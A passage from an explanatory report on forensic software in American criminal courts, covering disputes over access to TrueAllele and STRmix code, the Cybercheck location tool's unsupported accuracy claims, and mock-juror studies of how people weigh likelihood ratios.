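The appeals court reversed that decision in February 2021. It accepted that the code was a trade secret, but held that the law protects such secrets from business competitors and does not justify hiding relevant information from a defendant. Once the owner has shown that the material is secret, the defendant must show a particular need for it. The court told trial judges to consider:

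1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering the material, including support from an expert;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how a protective order or other measure could safeguard the company's property;
4. anything else particular to the case.

An expert's support mattered because of the same court's earlier decision in *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), which concerned BULLETTRAX, a device that makes three-dimensional images of bullets. The court had cancelled an order for the device's algorithms because nothing concrete in the record showed why the defence needed them. Pickett's lawyers, by contrast, had a 24-page declaration from Adams and an itemised list of what Adams wanted.

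The court did not accept that the validation studies made access unnecessary. Seven of the 36 studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. None of the studies checked whether the code correctly implemented the published method. Upturn, a group that works on fairness in technology, added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the state cited.

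The court was also unpersuaded by the eighteen other courts that had refused independent access to TrueAllele's code. Many had followed *Commonwealth v. Foley*, in which a Pennsylvania court reasoned in 2012 that scientists can validate a program without seeing its code. At the time, TrueAllele had two published validation studies, and Perlin was an author of both. Later courts cited *Foley* without further scrutiny, and the New Jersey judges called the resulting line of authority a "house of cards".

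They relied instead on *State v. Chun* (2008), in which New Jersey's Supreme Court made the manufacturer of the Alcotest 7110 breathalyser disclose its code. According to a defence lawyers' association that filed a brief in Pickett's case, independent reviewers found significant errors, two of which affected how prosecutors had used the results. The court still accepted the breathalyser as generally reliable, subject to conditions, and it stayed in use. The code review led to corrections, which may be a more realistic aim than having a whole technology excluded from court.

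The appeals court sent Pickett's case back to the trial judge, instructing him to order disclosure of the code and related materials under a protective order and then finish the *Frye* hearing. It left the details of the order to him but made clear that it found the state's terms too restrictive. By contrast, the model order that federal courts in northern California use for patent cases, where the commercial stakes can be very high, lets experts print parts of the code and sets no automatic financial penalty.

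### Mistakes in the court's reasoning

The court was right that validation studies alone may miss a difference between the code and the published method. New York's undisclosed step is a clear example. Some of the court's other arguments were weaker.

The opinion wrongly states that analysts discovered STRmix's coding errors after its developers were forced to reveal the code, and that the program gave false results in sixty cases. Users found the Queensland fault behind that figure, and correcting it changed the likelihood ratio (LR) in only 23 of the cases. Many pages later, the opinion acknowledges that testing had exposed the errors first. The misunderstanding came partly from the outside groups that filed briefs. STRmix (2021) published a correction within two weeks of the ruling.

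The court also argued that reading the code is the closest substitute for a test, because there is no true value to compare a likelihood ratio with. This argument omits calibration tests, which would probably reveal a program that regularly overstated its results. Code review is more useful for finding rare faults and undisclosed steps.

These mistakes suggest that the judges expected too much from reading code. They do not undermine the order for access, because the defence had to show only a rational basis for its request.

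### After the ruling

Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider. According to Cybergenetics, they complained that the court had disregarded hearings on TrueAllele in other states. The company listed seven states that had held them. It also said that it had made its code available for free inspection under a court protective order and that there had been no hearing on the code in Pickett's case.

The appeals court had not decided whether TrueAllele was reliable, so its ruling is a precedent only on access to source code. Secrecy was less of an issue in *United States v. Anderson*, a later federal case in Pennsylvania. According to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, the defence there acknowledged that Cybergenetics had let defence experts review its code in the past. The court found TrueAllele reliable in 2023.

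The same year, the New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Olenowski* replaced the *Frye* test in criminal cases with one similar to *Daubert*.

### STRmix in the Caneiro case

In November 2018, emergency crews responding to a house fire in Colts Neck, New Jersey, found a couple and their two young children dead. Prosecutors charged a relative, Paul Caneiro, with the four murders. Bode Technology, a private laboratory, used STRmix 2.5.11 on thirteen samples, most of them from latex gloves and a pair of jeans found at Caneiro's home. The state police laboratory later analysed two samples with version 2.8.0.

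The Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025) lists Bode's results. One sample from the jeans gave an LR of 470 sextillion (47 followed by 22 zeros) for one victim and 3.7 quintillion for Caneiro. The LRs for Caneiro on the gloves ranged from 1,900 to 45 quadrillion.

His lawyers moved to exclude the results in March 2022. The two sides agreed on a protective order that August, so the defence did not have to fight for the code. When the state added results from version 2.8.0, the trial court refused to postpone the hearing to give the defence time to prepare for them. New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed that decision in March 2024 and required the hearing to cover both versions. Judge Marc Lemieux eventually heard twelve days of testimony and argument.

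Adams had three days in November 2022 to examine the source code of version 2.5.11. He could not build a working copy, partly because he lacked a licence file, so he could not confirm that this was the code Bode had used. Adams testified that he had asked the developers' lawyer for help, but Lemieux concluded that Adams had not told the developers about the problem and had let eight months pass without trying again.

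Paul Martin, a computer scientist who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, examined both versions. When he ran into difficulties, he contacted the developers, who solved them. He called the code "quite good" and professionally written. But he had only "surfed" across it, reading some parts closely, and had not been looking for bugs. His contract did not include watching the program run.

### The dispute over independent verification

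The defence argued that a limited reading of the code could not replace independent verification and validation, a formal process in which people outside the development team check the software at each stage. Its experts relied on IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The standard assigns software one of four levels according to how much harm a failure could do. The most demanding checks require three kinds of independence:

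- technical, meaning that the people checking the code did not write it;
- managerial, meaning that they report to different managers;
- financial, meaning that the developer does not control their budget.

Adams put STRmix at the highest level because an error could deprive someone of their liberty. He said it had come closer to meeting the standard than any other program of its kind, but he did not believe in "partial credit". John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, was willing to work towards the third or fourth level but pointed out that the standard is voluntary. He testified that separate teams write and test the program, and that government salaries protect its developers from financial pressure. Adams replied that the developers' institute was too closely involved in both writing and testing.

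Mats Heimdahl, who heads the computer science department at the University of Minnesota, objected that STRmix's developers wrote their requirements document after the program existed. Engineers normally write down what a program must do and then test it against that document. His concern is reasonable, because a description based on the finished code may repeat the code's mistakes. Martin was less troubled. He found the document odd and short on detail, but thought a late one was better than none.

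The defence also argued that tests on known-source samples could not replace access to the code. A program can run different code whenever an input crosses some limit, so correct results for thousands of mixtures do not guarantee a correct result for the next one.

The state responded by pointing to how much STRmix had been tested. As of November 2024, 89 laboratory systems in the United States, comprising more than 100 laboratories, had validated the program and were using it. Buckleton added that it had been tested in nine billion comparisons with people who had not contributed to the sample. The state's witnesses also described the work of Steven Myers, a scientist at California's Department of Justice. STRmix can print each step of its calculations, and Myers found three coding errors by reproducing those calculations in a spreadsheet.

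Myers's work is some of the best evidence for the state because he worked outside the development team and checked whether the program did the calculations it was supposed to. His check was a form of verification, even though it did not follow the formal process the defence experts wanted.

### Why the judge admitted the results

Lemieux admitted the results from both versions in March 2025. He found that no rule requires STRmix to meet IEEE 1012 and that software can be reliable without following a particular development process. He also rejected the comparison with aircraft and radiation machines. When those fail, no one may be able to prevent the harm, but a DNA result reaches a jury through an expert whom the defence can cross-examine.

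That distinction is less convincing when defendants plead guilty and never reach a jury, as happened in many FST cases. Cross-examination also helps only if someone knows there is an error to ask about.

The Superior Court of New Jersey went too far in saying that verification "has nothing to do with the reliable functionality of a program". New York's laboratory had validated FST and then added a step that was not in the published method. Comparing the code with that method would have exposed the added step.

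Lemieux had a better argument for refusing to count every LR above 1 for a non-contributor as an error. Some non-contributors share enough alleles with a mixture by chance to receive one. In the FBI's validation study, 0.1% of non-contributors received an LR above 1, and 1.7% did when the analysts assumed one contributor too many. The studies he cited suggest that large LRs for non-contributors are as rare as they should be, which is what matters.

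The testing was less extensive and less independent than it appears from the headline numbers. STRmix can model a mixture once and then compare thousands of simulated people with the result. The 31-laboratory study tested about 20 million false contributors on its 2,825 mixtures, about 7,000 per mixture. Those comparisons are a good test of calibration, but they do not test the program's modelling of peaks on 20 million different samples. The nine billion comparisons have the same limitation.

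The developers also did some of the laboratories' work. Monica Ghannam, of the Union County prosecutor's laboratory, testified that her staff prepared the mixtures for its first STRmix validation and sent the data to the developers' institute, which ran the program and produced the charts. Her laboratory did not analyse the evidence against Caneiro. But Karl Reich, a defence expert, noticed that the studies from Bode and the state police used strikingly similar graphs and wording, and he suspected that those laboratories had outside help too. Lemieux saw no problem, reasoning that laboratory analysts have no personal stake in whether STRmix succeeds.

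He also gave weight to acceptance by other courts, though he insisted he had not followed them blindly. Long acceptance does not always settle whether evidence is reliable. In June 2026, the court in *State v. Lee* ordered a reliability hearing on fingerprint evidence, which courts had accepted for far longer than any DNA software.

### What the code reviews established

Lemieux said that passing a code review does not prove a program reliable, but he still counted Martin's favourable impression as a form of peer review. He wrote of the two experts: "Complete or incomplete, they did not find what they were looking for."

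A review that finds no faults is much stronger evidence that a program is sound if the review was complete. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing a serious fault, and a brief review would find such a fault one time in ten. If the review finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls only to about 47%. If a review with a 90% chance of finding such a fault found nothing, the probability would fall to about 9%.

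Both versions contained faults, according to the developers' published list. Version 2.5.11 is in the range of versions affected by the double penalty for stray peaks listed twice and by the storage fault in very long runs. Version 2.8.0 had the step-counting fault for ranges of contributor numbers. Martin came close to finding the storage fault when he noticed that version 2.8.0 had SafeMath, a feature that guards against numbers too large for the space reserved for them, and version 2.5.11 did not.

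The faults may not have affected Caneiro's results. An expert could find out without reading any code, by looking for duplicate peaks in the input files and checking the number of steps in each run and the setting for the number of contributors.

The protective orders can also prevent experts from using what they learn in one case in the next. Adams had told the *Pickett* court that his 2015 review of STRmix revealed potential problems he could not have learned about in any other way. In Caneiro's case, he said that earlier confidentiality agreements prevented him from describing them. Lemieux understandably gave little weight to unspecified flaws. But under such restrictions, each defendant has to pay for the same search again. A protective order could let an expert report a suspected fault to other courts under seal, which would still keep the code from competitors.

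### Running the program in court

The defence made its most revealing challenge in the hearing without using source code. Christopher Godin, one of Caneiro's lawyers, had trained in STRmix and ran it on a laptop while he cross-examined Danielle Reed, the Bode analyst. Using the same settings and data as the laboratory, he reproduced its results. He then used STRmix to compare a sample from the inside of a glove with a member of the family whom Reed had ruled out by eye. The program gave an LR of 9,730 in favour of that person having contributed.

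Reed feared she had made a mistake and, in her words, was "freaking out". After a break, she explained that Bode's rules at the time had let her exclude the person because of a mismatch at one locus where the chart contained an unidentified allele. The laboratory had since stopped excluding people on that basis. Lemieux found her explanation credible, and the LR was below Bode's threshold for reporting a result.

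Still, the rerun showed that an exclusion in the original report had depended on a laboratory rule that Bode later abandoned. Neither a perfect program nor a complete code review would have revealed this.

Relatives raise a similar problem in the results from the outside of another glove. Caneiro's LR as the second contributor was 1,900, while three of the victims had LRs of 9,000, 2,600 and 85 in the same position. Each LR compared the named person with an unknown, unrelated person, so the LRs don't show which family member best explains the result, although Bode noted that only one of the victims could have been present with Caneiro. To address that question, an expert has to run the program again with propositions that name the relatives.

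### What else a defence needs

Pickett's lawyers asked for much more than source code, and the experience in Caneiro's case supports most of their list:

| Material | What an expert can check |
|---|---|
| The exact version used, in a form that runs | Whether published faults apply to it, and whether the code under review produced the results |
| Settings for each run | How the LR changes with the number of contributors, the peak threshold or the propositions |
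| Raw data from the genetic analyser | Which peaks the analyst removed, and whether another threshold would change the result |
| Run logs and diagnostics | Whether the random walks agreed, and how long they ran |
| Error reports and change logs | What the developers corrected later, and whether the fault could affect this sample |
| Full validation data, including unexpected results | How the program performed on samples as difficult as this one |

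STRmix starts eight random walks at once. Buckleton testified that they usually give similar results, but that about one time in ten, one walk diverges from the rest. The program prints an easily overlooked figure, the Gelman-Rubin diagnostic, which rises when the walks' results differ. Buckleton would tolerate a value of about 1.2. A high value gives the defence a reason to ask for another run, though it does not prove that the LR is wrong.

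Validation data matter most near the limits of what a laboratory has tested. On one glove, the LR for Caneiro was 200 million, although the contributor in question had left only about 3% of the DNA. Reich testified that Bode's threshold was 5%. The state pointed to testimony that Bode had tested some mixtures with contributors as low as 3%. To assess the LR, a court would want to know how many such mixtures Bode had tested and what the LRs were for real contributors and for other people. The jeans help little with this question. Lemieux was impressed that STRmix and ordinary DNA analysis both pointed to the same victim there, but that person had left plenty of DNA.

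A defendant can sometimes get a result excluded with this kind of information alone. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), the defence conceded that STRmix rested on reliable methods and argued only that the DNA on a handgun probably came from six people, when the program's use was limited to five. The analyst's best estimate was five, but she could not rule out six. The federal court in southern California excluded the result after hearing from the analyst and one other expert.

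Most of these materials are of little use without someone who can interpret them. Reading all of TrueAllele's code at Perlin's pace would take 17,000 hours and cost $1.7 million at $100 an hour. A focused review would cost far less, but Martin's evidence shows what a defence loses when it pays for only a general review. Caneiro had four public defenders, one of them trained in STRmix, and five expert witnesses. He still waited three years for a ruling, and a statistician his lawyers had planned to call never submitted a report. A court that orders access for a defendant with fewer resources may also have to provide money for an expert and enough time to run the program.

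## Cybercheck's accuracy figures in murder trials

Caneiro's lawyers could rerun STRmix because the laboratory had kept its data and settings. In at least 13 other American cases, prosecutors planned to use reports from Cybercheck, an AI tool that kept almost nothing that an expert could rerun. The reports placed suspects near crime scenes and gave accuracy percentages instead of likelihood ratios (LRs). Two men in Akron, Ohio, received life sentences for murder after juries heard Cybercheck's results.

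### The method and the percentages

Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold Cybercheck to police for as little as $309 a case, according to WIRED's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024). The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that an officer entered the details of a case and more than 700 algorithms then searched public data without human help.

Mosher explained the method to the jury in an Akron murder trial, which the Ohio Court of Appeals reviewed in *State v. Black* (2024). He said Cybercheck first collects a person's email addresses, social media accounts and other identifiers into a "cyber profile". Apps on the person's phone constantly try to connect to wireless networks, and each network has a physical location, so an attempted connection shows where the phone was. In the earlier trial that led to *State v. Mahdi* (2023), he said the method could locate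 someone to within about 25 metres.

It is unclear how Cybercheck could learn that a phone had tried to connect. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training company whose courses Mosher had taken, told WIRED that an analyst would have to intercept the signal or get access to the device or the network's logs. None of that is public data, and Lee said obtaining it requires a search warrant. When WIRED asked, Global Intelligence said there was "no specific single source" for the information.

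Three cases show the kind of figures the company gave:

| Defendant | Accuracy figure | What Cybercheck reported |
|---|---|---|
| Phillip Mendoza, Ohio | 93.13% | His profile contacted two wireless devices near a shooting |
| Sergio Cerna, Texas | 97.25% | His profile contacted a wireless printer near a crime scene |
| Deshawn Coleman and Eric Farrey, Ohio | 98.2% | Their profiles were linked to a security camera's Wi-Fi near a killing |

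The first two figures come from Cybercheck's reports. Mosher gave the third in testimony, according to a defence filing described in a 2024 NBC News article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The filing did not explain how he calculated it.

Mosher testified that the algorithms took conflicting information into account when they calculated an accuracy score, such as signs that an email address belonged to someone else. Cybercheck then discarded that information and kept no record of the calculation. The percentages therefore seem to be confidence scores calculated by the software, not measured success rates. Their two decimal places also suggest a formula, because even a test on 10,000 people whose whereabouts were known would leave a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way.

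Mosher told the jury in Adarus Black's trial that Cybercheck had run about 2,900 location searches since January 2021 and that only one had put a person in the wrong place. That is 99.97% accuracy, which does not fit the figures in the table. If those figures meant the share of reports that were right, 2,900 searches should have produced roughly 50 to 200 errors. About 1,900 of the searches were for past locations. Police usually ask for a past location because they don't know where the person was, so it is hard to see how anyone could have counted the mistakes.

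### Why "98% accurate" does not mean 98% probable

Even a properly measured accuracy rate would not give the probability that a particular report is right. As an illustration, suppose a tool is right 98% of the time about each person, whether or not that person was at the scene. Police run it on 1,000 people, only one of whom was there. (Cybercheck's real error rates are unknown.)

The tool will almost certainly flag the person who was there. It will also flag about 20 of the 999 who were not, because 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20. The probability that a flagged person was at the scene is therefore:

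0.98 / (0.98 + 19.98) ≈ 0.047, or about 5%

The LR compares how often the tool flags people who were there with how often it flags people who were not:

LR = 0.98 / 0.02 = 49

New York's DNA laboratory would have called a likelihood ratio of 49 "moderate" support. A juror who hears "98% accurate" and concludes that the defendant was 98% likely to have been at the scene is transposing the conditional. That conclusion would be right only if the prior odds were even.

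Police normally gave Cybercheck the name of a suspect, not a list of 1,000 strangers, so the prior odds were often much higher than 1 to 999. But this also makes it easy for a worthless tool to look accurate. Suppose that 98 of every 100 suspects police submit were at the scene. A program that answered "present" every time, without looking at any data, would be right 98% of the time. Its likelihood ratio would be 1, because it would give the same answer whether or not the suspect was there.

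### One report, two dates

Mendoza's case suggests Cybercheck may have had this problem. In August 2020, two men shot at a car in Akron and killed a 20-month-old boy, Tyree Halsell. Police came to suspect Mendoza, but location data from Sprint and Google did not place him at the scene. Two years later, a Cybercheck report put his profile there just after 9 p.m., with 93.13% accuracy.

His lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the report was for the wrong day. The shooting happened on 2 August, but someone at the police department had apparently entered 20 August. Cybercheck later produced a second report with the correct date. Everything else was the same, including the wireless devices, the time of day and the accuracy figure.

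Global Intelligence stood by both reports and told WIRED that it was "not uncommon" to find the same profile and device at a location on another date. For both to be correct, Mendoza would have had to visit the address twice, arriving at the same time and staying for the same period. A simpler explanation is that the date made no difference to the result. In that case, police would have received the report for 2 August whether or not he was there, and its likelihood ratio would be 1.

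One pair of reports can't show that Cybercheck always behaved this way. The company could easily have tested the explanation by running the search again for several other dates.

### The Summit County cases

Prosecutors in Summit County, which includes Akron, used or intended to use Cybercheck reports in ten cases. The first two defendants to go to trial did not challenge the tool, and both were convicted.

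Salah Mahdi stood trial for killing a police informant in a barbershop just before 6:50 p.m. Phone company records placed his phone in the area at 5:30 and elsewhere at 7:13. Mosher testified that the phone was close to the barbershop at several points between 6:30 and 6:45. After the jury convicted him, Mahdi argued on appeal that his lawyer should have asked for a *Daubert* hearing on Cybercheck's reliability.

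In December 2023 the Ohio Court of Appeals ruled that Mahdi had not shown a reasonable probability of a different verdict. The other evidence was substantial. A wounded survivor picked out Mahdi's photograph sixteen months after the shooting but refused to discuss it at trial, and a shell casing carried DNA consistent with that of Mahdi's mother, with whom he lived. The court also wrote that phone records put Mahdi in the area at the time of the murder, but the times given in its opinion do not establish that. Of the location data the opinion describes, only Cybercheck's covered the minutes before the shooting.

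In Black's case, someone in a passing car shot an 18-year-old woman. Mosher testified that the profiles of Black and the car's driver were together near the intersection at the time. Because Black's lawyers had not objected to this testimony, the Ohio Court of Appeals could reverse only if an obvious error had changed the outcome. It assumed "without deciding" that the testimony was improper and upheld the conviction in March 2024. Witnesses had seen Black leave a party with the driver and return with him, and he had then spent 19 months on the run. Neither appeal decided whether Cybercheck works.

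Defendants in later cases asked for the software, the sources it used and the data behind its accuracy figures. In June 2023 a judge ordered prosecutors to provide the software and data to Javion Rankin, who faced a murder charge. Prosecutors said they could not obtain the algorithms, and the judge excluded the Cybercheck report. Another judge gave prosecutors 48 hours to produce similar material for brothers Demonte and Demetrius Carr, and then excluded the report in their case.

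In a different case, Mosher had offered to spend days showing defence experts how the technology worked, but he would not "blindly send" them the material, even under a protective order.

The Ohio Court of Appeals reversed both exclusions in September 2024. It reversed the one in *State v. Rankin* (2024) because the judge had tried to reproduce Cybercheck's results on Google and had included images from the search in the order, and judges may not gather their own evidence in this way. In *State v. Carr* (2024), the court held that the judge should first have considered a milder remedy, such as a delay, a subpoena to the company or a *Daubert* hearing, which the Carrs had never requested. It did not decide whether prosecutors can be responsible for producing the data of a private company whose product is only for law enforcement.

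### Data that no longer existed

The disputes over disclosure resembled the fight over TrueAllele's source code, but Cybercheck's code would have been much less useful. An expert with TrueAllele's code can run it on the original DNA data. Cybercheck had not kept the web pages and records behind its reports, so even with the code, an expert could not check, for example, why it had attributed a particular AOL email address to Mendoza.

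Mosher testified in Texas that keeping everything was unrealistic because it came to "zettabytes of data". The report on Coleman and Farrey drew on 1.1 petabytes, about a millionth of a zettabyte. That is still a lot to store, but the company needed to save only the pages that linked each identifier to a suspect and each suspect to a place.

Defence experts saw little of how Cybercheck worked, and what they saw raised doubts. Mosher had testified that it had about a million lines of code, but according to Malarcik, experts in one case saw a couple of hundred lines, which searched public websites for information about a person. In Coleman and Farrey's case, the experts could not find the social media accounts listed in the Cybercheck report, which also attributed one email address to both men.

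### When prosecutors had to defend the tool

Requests for a reliability hearing were more effective than requests for code. Malarcik secured a date for a *Daubert* hearing in Mendoza's case, and prosecutors withdrew the Cybercheck evidence two days before the hearing. They then withdrew reports in three more cases, involving four men accused of murder. Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024 and received a sentence of at least 15 years.

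In Texas, a hearing did begin in January 2024. Deputies investigating a woman's murder had found threatening messages on the phone of her former boyfriend, Sergio Cerna, but nothing that placed him near the scene. Cybercheck linked him to a wireless printer there. By the time of the hearing, nobody could find the printer, and the prosecutor, Lisa Borden, dropped the evidence before the defence had cross-examined Mosher. A jury convicted Cerna without it. His case and Mendoza's, which ended in a guilty plea, show that a report can be unreliable even when the person it names is guilty.

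A New York judge excluded Cybercheck evidence in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted, according to the NBC News article in the AI Incident Database.

Simple enquiries also exposed problems with Mosher's testimony. He told a Colorado court that he had been an expert witness in two Canadian cases. When a defence investigator contacted the prosecutors in Canada, they said Mosher had not testified in either. The Colorado prosecutors later dropped the charges, and their filing gave no reason.

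Mosher's accounts of peer review also conflicted. He testified in two Akron cases that nobody had peer-reviewed the software, but in a third he said the University of Saskatchewan had. The 47-page document he supplied as proof looked like a set of instructions. The university said it had not helped write the document and that its research for the company had never been peer-reviewed.

Brian Stano, a Summit County prosecutor, attributed the allegations about Mosher's testimony to something "lost in translation". By the time of WIRED's investigation, the county sheriff's office had confirmed it was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath.

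### The company's defence and the experience of police

Global Intelligence's main defence is that others can check its reports. Mosher testified that a skilled investigator who started from a Cybercheck report would reach "the exact same results" using public sources. The company told WIRED that analysts working with police reproduce its findings by hand, and that cases go ahead only on evidence that police have verified. Brad Gessner, chief counsel to the Summit County prosecutor, said that in the cases that went to trial, detectives had found some of the same information as Cybercheck.

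Gessner's point is weaker than it sounds, because police supplied the starting information. In Black's case they gave Mosher the phone numbers to analyse, and in Mendoza's they asked about a named man at a known address. A result that matches what detectives already suspected is good evidence only if the tool would have given a different result when the detectives were wrong.

Several agencies tried to verify Cybercheck's leads independently, with poor results. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation served a warrant on an email provider, which replied that the address in the report had never existed. Detectives in Aurora, Colorado, visited a house where Cybercheck had located a router, but the resident, who had lived there for more than 20 years, had never owned a router by that name. An analyst in Mississippi called Cybercheck's information about suspects in a missing-child case "completely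 false".

Cybercheck also had some successes. Aurora's police department said it had helped in two of their five cases, although neither had led to an arrest. In Illinois, a Cybercheck report placed an abducted girl and her mother in Oregon, and police later learned that they had lived there. But the report included no supporting evidence, so police could not use it to get a search warrant. The girl returned to her father only after a shop worker in North Carolina recognised the mother from a television programme.

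These checks took little effort, but most came after agencies had bought the tool. The company offered free trial searches, and officers recommended the tool to one another. Summit County's prosecutors asked the state bureau's cybercrime unit for its opinion before using Cybercheck in court. Gessner recalled the unit replying that the technology made sense and that the unit would love to have it. The bureau later paid $30,000 for a trial contract, submitted more than a dozen cases and decided not to renew. Borden, the Texas prosecutor, had tried Cybercheck because it was new and she was curious to "see how far we can get". Gessner told WIRED that his office was asking other companies whether they could provide the same service.

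## Experiments on how jurors weigh statistics and machine output

Two Akron juries heard Cybercheck's results and convicted, but juries deliberate in private, so nobody knows how much weight they gave the tool. Psychologists study this kind of question by giving mock jurors a short account of a case, adding some forensic evidence and measuring how much their opinions change. Mock jurors usually change their opinions less than Bayes' rule requires, but they also make mistakes that can hurt a defendant.

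### How far a match moves people

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, gave 144 undergraduates a case about a masked man who robbed a liquor store. Police had caught a suspect near the shop and found the mask and the money in a bin. On that evidence, the students put the probability of the suspect's guilt at 25% on average. They then read that a hair from the mask was indistinguishable from the suspect's and that 2% of people have such hair. If the robber's own hair was certain to match, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.02, or 50.

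Half the students read that there was only a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent. The rest read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. Both descriptions carry the same information, but the average final estimate was 72% in the "2% chance" group and 53% in the "20,000 people" group.

The wording also affected which mistakes students made. In the "2% chance" group, 16 of 72 students answered exactly 98%, the figure someone gets by transposing the conditional and subtracting 2% from 100%, compared with 3 of 72 in the "20,000 people" group. A few of these answers may have been right, because a student whose initial estimate was 50% should have ended at 98%. Another 18 students, 12 of them in the "20,000 people" group, gave the hair no weight, which is the defence lawyer's fallacy.

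If all the students had applied Bayes' rule to their own starting estimates, their final estimates would have averaged 93%. The real average was 63%. Researchers express this kind of shortfall as an effective LR, meaning the LR that would have moved a person who followed Bayes' rule by the same amount:

effective LR = posterior odds / prior odds = (0.63 / 0.37) / (0.25 / 0.75) ≈ 5

On average, then, the students treated an LR of 50 as if it were about 5.

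Thompson and Schumann also tested whether people would spot the fallacies when someone argued for them. They told 73 other students about a detective who thought a murder suspect 10% likely to be guilty, then learned that he shared the killer's blood type, found in 1% of people. Every student read a prosecutor's argument that the suspect was now 99% likely to be guilty, and a defence argument that the blood type meant little because 2,000 people in the city had it. Fifty students accepted the defence argument, 21 accepted the prosecution's, and 16 rejected both. On average, the students put the probability of guilt at 28%, compared with 92% under Bayes' rule.

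The prosecutor's argument may even have backfired. Of the 37 students who had read only that argument when they first answered, 18 gave the blood type no weight. Thompson and Schumann suggest that these students sensed a flaw in the reasoning and rejected the evidence along with it.

### The same number for DNA and for a shoeprint

Undergraduates are a narrow sample, and hair comparison has a poor reputation. *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) recruited 541 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The case was a sexual assault in which the defendant had a credible alibi and did not fit the victim's first description. An expert linked him to the scene by either DNA on a tap or a shoeprint on a waxed floor.

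The expert gave the strength of the evidence as a match probability (1 in 100 or 1 in a million), a likelihood ratio (100 or a million) or a verbal label ("moderate" or "very strong" support). Before this testimony, when the forensic test was inconclusive, 3.6% of participants would have convicted. Afterwards, 24.1% convicted on the DNA evidence and 9.9% on the shoeprint evidence, although the expert gave the same figures for both.

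A stronger figure raised the conviction rate only when the expert gave a match probability. With LRs or labels, the difference between a hundred and a million had no significant effect on verdicts. (The article's abstract states that verdicts followed the strength of the DNA evidence in every format, but the regression it reports, which pools DNA and shoeprints, does not show this.)

Participants also estimated the chances of guilt, and the answer format greatly affected their estimates. About half typed in odds, while the others ticked one of 17 boxes running from "impossible" to "certain", most of them spaced by factors of ten. The table compares the weight people gave the evidence in these experiments. The first two rows come from average probabilities, and the DNA figures are averages calculated after the researchers capped extreme answers.

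| Experiment | LR implied by the testimony | Effective LR |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Schumann, hair | 50 | About 5 |
| Thompson and Schumann, blood type | 100 | About 3.5 |
| Thompson and Newman, DNA, typed odds | 100 | 5.5 |
| Thompson and Newman, DNA, typed odds | 1 million | 13 |
| Thompson and Newman, DNA and shoeprints, boxes | 100 | About 10 |
| Thompson and Newman, DNA and shoeprints, boxes | 1 million | About 100 |

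Thompson and Newman think that people find it easier to tick a box marked "999,999 chances in 1 million" than to come up with such a number themselves, so some of the apparent undervaluing may come from the way researchers ask. But Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) point out in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* that people may simply choose a position some way up the list, whatever numbers are printed there.

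Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how people understand likelihood ratios, including several of their own. A stated likelihood ratio of a million often raised the odds people assigned by a median factor of less than 10. People underweighted the evidence whether it was presented as a numerical likelihood ratio, a match probability or a verbal label.

### Undervaluing compared with what?

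A juror who treats an LR of a million as 100 is not necessarily making a mistake. The expert's figure covers only a coincidental match, and the juror may also suspect a laboratory error or planted evidence. Thompson and Newman built these doubts into their standard of comparison. They asked participants how likely each one was and calculated the weight that those answers justified:

LR = 1 / [F + M(1 − F) + E(1 − M)(1 − F)]

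F is the probability that someone framed the defendant, M is the probability of a coincidental match, and E is the probability that the laboratory wrongly reports a match. If a juror accepts the expert's 1 in a million for M but puts E at 1 in 1,000 and F at 1 in 10,000, the justified likelihood ratio is about 900. A smaller M would hardly change this ratio, because E makes up most of the sum of the three probabilities.

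By this measure, participants who ticked boxes gave the DNA about the right weight but undervalued the shoeprint by a factor of about 30. Those who typed odds gave the evidence far too little weight. Their median effective likelihood ratio was 1.5, when about 98 would have been justified given their own doubts.

People can also overvalue evidence. Thompson and Newman describe an earlier experiment in which members of a county jury pool considered a DNA match with a probability of 1 in a trillion. When the chance of a laboratory error was high, the participants gave the match more weight than they should have under Bayes' rule.

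In the 2015 experiment, a large figure also seemed to make participants trust the whole investigation more. The expert admitted under cross-examination that his number did not cover laboratory error or planted evidence. Participants who heard the stronger version of his testimony still thought laboratory error and planted evidence less likely than those who heard the weaker version did. This is a danger with DNA software, whose LRs are far larger and usually leave out the same risks.

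### Few steps between weak and strong

Jurors may not distinguish much between one large LR and another. Morrison and colleagues noticed that most experiments in which participants responded to the size of the LR compared a value of 100 or lower with one of 450 or higher. In an experiment that used five values, participants gave similar answers for 5 and 55, and higher answers, again similar to each other, for 550, 5,500 and 550,000. The reviewers suggest that many people have a single threshold, somewhere between 100 and 450, and treat all LRs above it alike.

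If jurors barely distinguish between likelihood ratios (LRs) above some threshold, a fault that turned an LR of a million into a billion would have little effect on them, while one that turned 50 into 500 could matter a good deal. The threshold is still a hypothesis. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) cites a fingerprint experiment that found no significant difference between LRs ranging from 10 to 100,000, although that range crosses the supposed threshold.

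The type of forensic evidence can influence jurors more than the number presented with it. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (2020), Garrett, Crozier and Grady gave 897 mock jurors written testimony about either a fingerprint or a voice comparison. The odds of a guilty verdict were about seven times as high with the fingerprint. An increase of that size would raise a 20% conviction rate to about 64%.

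### Weak support that counts against the side it supports

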